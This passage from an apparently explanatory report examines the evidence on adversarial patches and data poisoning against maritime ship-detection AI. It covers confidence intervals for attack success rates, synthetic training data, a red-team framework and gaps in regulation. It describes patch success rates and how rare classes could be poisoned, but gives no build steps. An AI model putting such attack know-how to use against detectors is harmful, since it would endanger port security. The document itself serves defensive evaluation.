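In one of Reifschneider's tests, a patch built with full knowledge of the detector hid 6 boats out of 33, or 18%. A second set of 33 images would probably give a different rate. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the range of true rates that fit such a result:

- interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 6/33 and n = 33, the interval is (0.240 ± 0.144) / 1.116, or about 9% to 34%, so the patch might hide as few as one boat in 11 or as many as one in three.

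The same uncertainty affects comparisons. Patches hid only 5% to 8% of boats from the detector with an unfamiliar design. If the 8% was 3 boats out of 37, its interval runs from about 3% to 21%, which overlaps the interval for the white-box attack. An unfamiliar design probably gives some protection, since the rates against it were consistently lower, but the experiment cannot show how much.

Narrowing the interval to about five percentage points either side of 18% would take roughly 230 images. Reifschneider had only 261 images of hostile USVs, and most of them had to go into training.

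Failed attacks need similarly careful interpretation. He tried 420 times to make a detector report a hostile boat as harmless and never succeeded. If the attempts were independent and the true success rate were p, the chance of 420 failures would be (1 − p)⁴²⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.7%, so a higher rate would be hard to reconcile with the result.

But the 420 attempts were not independent, because they reused the same few dozen images with different patches, target classes and viewing conditions. If they amount to only 35 independent attempts, the same calculation gives a limit of about 8% instead of one below 1%. The true limit lies between the two, depending on how much the attempts on each image had in common. A port could tolerate a rate below 1% much more easily than a rate of 8%, at which a patch would make about one hostile boat in 12 look harmless.

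Reifschneider made this kind of adjustment in his tests of boats' movements, basing his intervals on the number of recorded voyages instead of the number of simulated attacks built from them. One check caught all nine simulated attacks by boats labelled as sailing vessels, but these attacks came from only five voyages, so the interval for the detection rate runs from 57% to 100%.

A confidence interval does not correct for an unrepresentative sample. Photographs of hostile USVs on the web may show the best-known designs, in good light and at close range. Adding a thousand similar photographs would narrow the interval without making the estimate more accurate for other designs seen at dusk.

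### How scarcity helps the attacker

The shortage of data can also increase the risk itself, because it leads developers to rely on the same public datasets and pretrained models. Their systems can then inherit the same faults. Attacks also become easier to prepare, because someone who develops an adversarial patch using a popular dataset may be testing it on something close to the real target.

Rare classes may be easier to poison. In Reifschneider's collection, 30 corrupted examples would be a tenth of the hostile craft but only 0.04% of all labelled vessels, so a check of randomly chosen labels would probably miss them. But one person could inspect all 300 examples of hostile craft in a day, so developers can protect a small class with little work if they know to check it.

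Small datasets also give adversarial training less to learn from, and theory suggests that a model needs more examples to resist attacks than to be accurate on unaltered images. An attacker who owns a boat doesn't have this shortage, because they can photograph it from every angle, in any weather, as often as they like.

These links are plausible, but maritime experiments have barely tested them:

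| Proposed link | Evidence from maritime data |
|---|---|
| Shared training images help attacks transfer | Partly tested. Patches transferred between three detectors that Liu and colleagues trained on HRSC2016. |
| A poisoned dataset or starting model spreads a fault to several systems | Not tested |
| A rare class needs fewer poisoned examples | Not tested. The clean-label studies did not vary the size of the class. |
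| Too little data weakens adversarial training | Not tested under attack. The study that rebuilt its attacks during training measured only ordinary detection. |

Even the partial test does not identify the cause, because the three detectors shared a design as well as training images. Training one detector of the same design on different ship images would distinguish between these two explanations and take little work.

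### Synthetic images and replayed tracks

The quickest way to get more data is to generate it. Hong and colleagues made about 90% of their SAR images with CycleGAN, which learns to translate one kind of image into another. They trained it on 20,000 pairs of optical and SAR images, few of which contained vessels, then used it to convert optical images into synthetic SAR images. They acknowledge that a gap remains between synthetic and real images.

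That gap is especially serious for research on attacks. The synthetic radar image is generated entirely from the optical one, so a wooden boat that real radar would barely register may look as clear as a steel one. Researchers also cannot use such a pair to test whether comparing sensors exposes an attack, because the two images are not independent observations. The best detector's average precision rose from 0.586 with optical images alone to 0.629 with both kinds, but it is unclear how much of that gain would remain with real radar.

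Researchers also invent suspicious voyages. Oliva, Tomei and Setola (2026), in *Geometry-Informed Maritime Anomaly Detection Using Probabilistic Roadmaps*, distorted Baltic AIS tracks, in some cases with undersea cables in mind, and trained a model to recognise the altered ones. The model's ROC AUC was 0.837, meaning it would rate a randomly chosen altered voyage as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one about 84% of the time. This score measures how well the model detects the distortions the researchers created, and a real saboteur may behave differently.

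Replaying recorded tracks, as Reifschneider did, keeps more of the irregularity of real traffic. But AIS tracks are an imperfect substitute for radar tracks, partly because they update less often. When he spaced the simulated reports according to the gaps in ordinary AIS traffic, typically about three minutes, his checks' detection rate fell by 3 to 5 percentage points for attacks that began close to the site and by 10 to 14 points for those that began farthest away. Radar's more frequent updates should help, but its tracks have faults of their own. His first priority for future work is synchronised recordings from a shore camera and a radar.

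### Sea trials and red teams

Trials at sea avoid many of these substitutions. Walter and colleagues worked in Plymouth's waters, at a NATO exercise in Portugal and in a laboratory with real ship equipment. Sunlight and salt affected their results in ways a simulation might have missed. But they studied one experimental system and published no success rates. A trial becomes much more useful if the team decides beforehand what counts as a success, records every attempt and repeats the test on different days.

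Their trials were part of a red-team exercise, in which a team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. They organised it with a framework of their own called RED-AI, which has five steps:

1. **Scope.** The team and the owner agree on the aims, limits, access and safety rules, and on how the team will disclose what it finds.
2. **Information and threat modelling.** The team studies the model, its data, its suppliers and its surroundings to decide which attacks are realistic.
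3. **Evaluation.** It tests attacks across the model's life, from development to retirement, and ranks them by ease, effect and benefit to the attacker.
4. **Reporting and mitigation.** It tells the owner what failed and how to fix it, and notes what it could not test.
5. **Validation and retesting.** It checks that the fixes work, and repeats the evaluation as new attacks appear.

The exercise revealed organisational faults that a test of the detector alone would have missed. The university's marine station did not list the AI program in its software records, so staff could have overlooked it when fixing vulnerabilities. The team also found no specific policy or risk assessment for attacks on AI.

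Walter and colleagues tried RED-AI on only one system and did not compare it with another method, though they call it highly effective. They also left the reporting and retesting steps out of their paper to avoid repetition, so readers cannot tell whether the fixes worked. A red team can prove that a weakness exists, but it cannot estimate how often real attackers would exploit it, and failing to find a weakness does not show that the system is safe.

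Cichocki recommends digital twins, which are detailed virtual copies of ships or ports, and international sharing of information about attacks. A digital twin allows dangerous tests to be run safely, but it cannot reveal an attack that exploits something missing from the simulation. Shared incident reports would describe real events, but to help measure risk they would need to include the original sensor data and the number of vessels the system handled without trouble, because ten failures among 1,000 vessels is a much higher rate than ten among a million. Companies also have commercial reasons not to report failures.

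### What the rules require

Regulation could force more testing and reporting, but the main rules either do not cover most maritime monitoring or are voluntary. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has designed a code for autonomous cargo ships, and a voluntary version is to come before a mandatory one. The code sets goals for safe operation but does not require systems to reach a set score when tested with adversarial inputs. It does not cover port cameras, fisheries agencies' satellite models or naval craft.

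Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and requires developers to address data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components and adversarial inputs where appropriate. The act also requires developers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, which could help fill the gap in the record.

However, the act exempts systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes. Its list of high-risk uses includes safety components for road traffic but not for shipping. Article 15 does not apply directly to AI in ship equipment covered by the EU's marine equipment law, although lawmakers must take its requirements into account when they update the rules for that equipment. Article 15 would therefore often not cover an ordinary ship detector used by a port or fisheries agency, though it might cover some uses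 in policing or border control.

In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a taxonomy of attacks that applies to any sector. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and access, and describes defences and their limits. A port could use it to write a contract or plan a red-team exercise. But it is voluntary guidance and does not set a pass mark for ship detectors.

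### The argument for acting on evidence from elsewhere

Some would say that it is a mistake to wait for maritime data before defending against these attacks. Ship detectors often use the same YOLO models as other camera systems, and developers train them in the same way. Researchers have demonstrated poisoning and adversarial patches so often in other fields that a developer should assume ship detectors are vulnerable too. A port doesn't need to know the exact probability of an attack before it checks file hashes or compares camera detections with radar, because these measures are fairly cheap and also catch ordinary faults.

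This argument is convincing about whether the weaknesses exist, but not about how large they are. The method that made a detector report a car as a bus in more than 90% of trials failed in all 420 of Reifschneider's attempts to make a hostile boat look harmless. Applying the road figure to ports would have badly overestimated that attack. *AutoDetect* raises similar doubts about military use, and tests whether poisoning works differently on military vehicles, using images collected and labelled for the study. It describes the result as only a first indication because the collection was small.

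The size of the risk matters most when a defence has a drawback. Suppose adversarial training halves the success rate of patches but makes the camera miss one more hostile boat in every 100, whether or not it carries a patch. If patches work 18% of the time, the camera detects 9 more of every 100 boats that carry one, so the training reduces missed boats overall only if more than about 11% of hostile boats carry patches. This break-even share is about 22% if patches work 9% of the time and 6% if they work 34% of the time, the two ends of the Wilson interval. Better experiments could narrow that range, but only records of real attacks could show what share of hostile boats carry patches.
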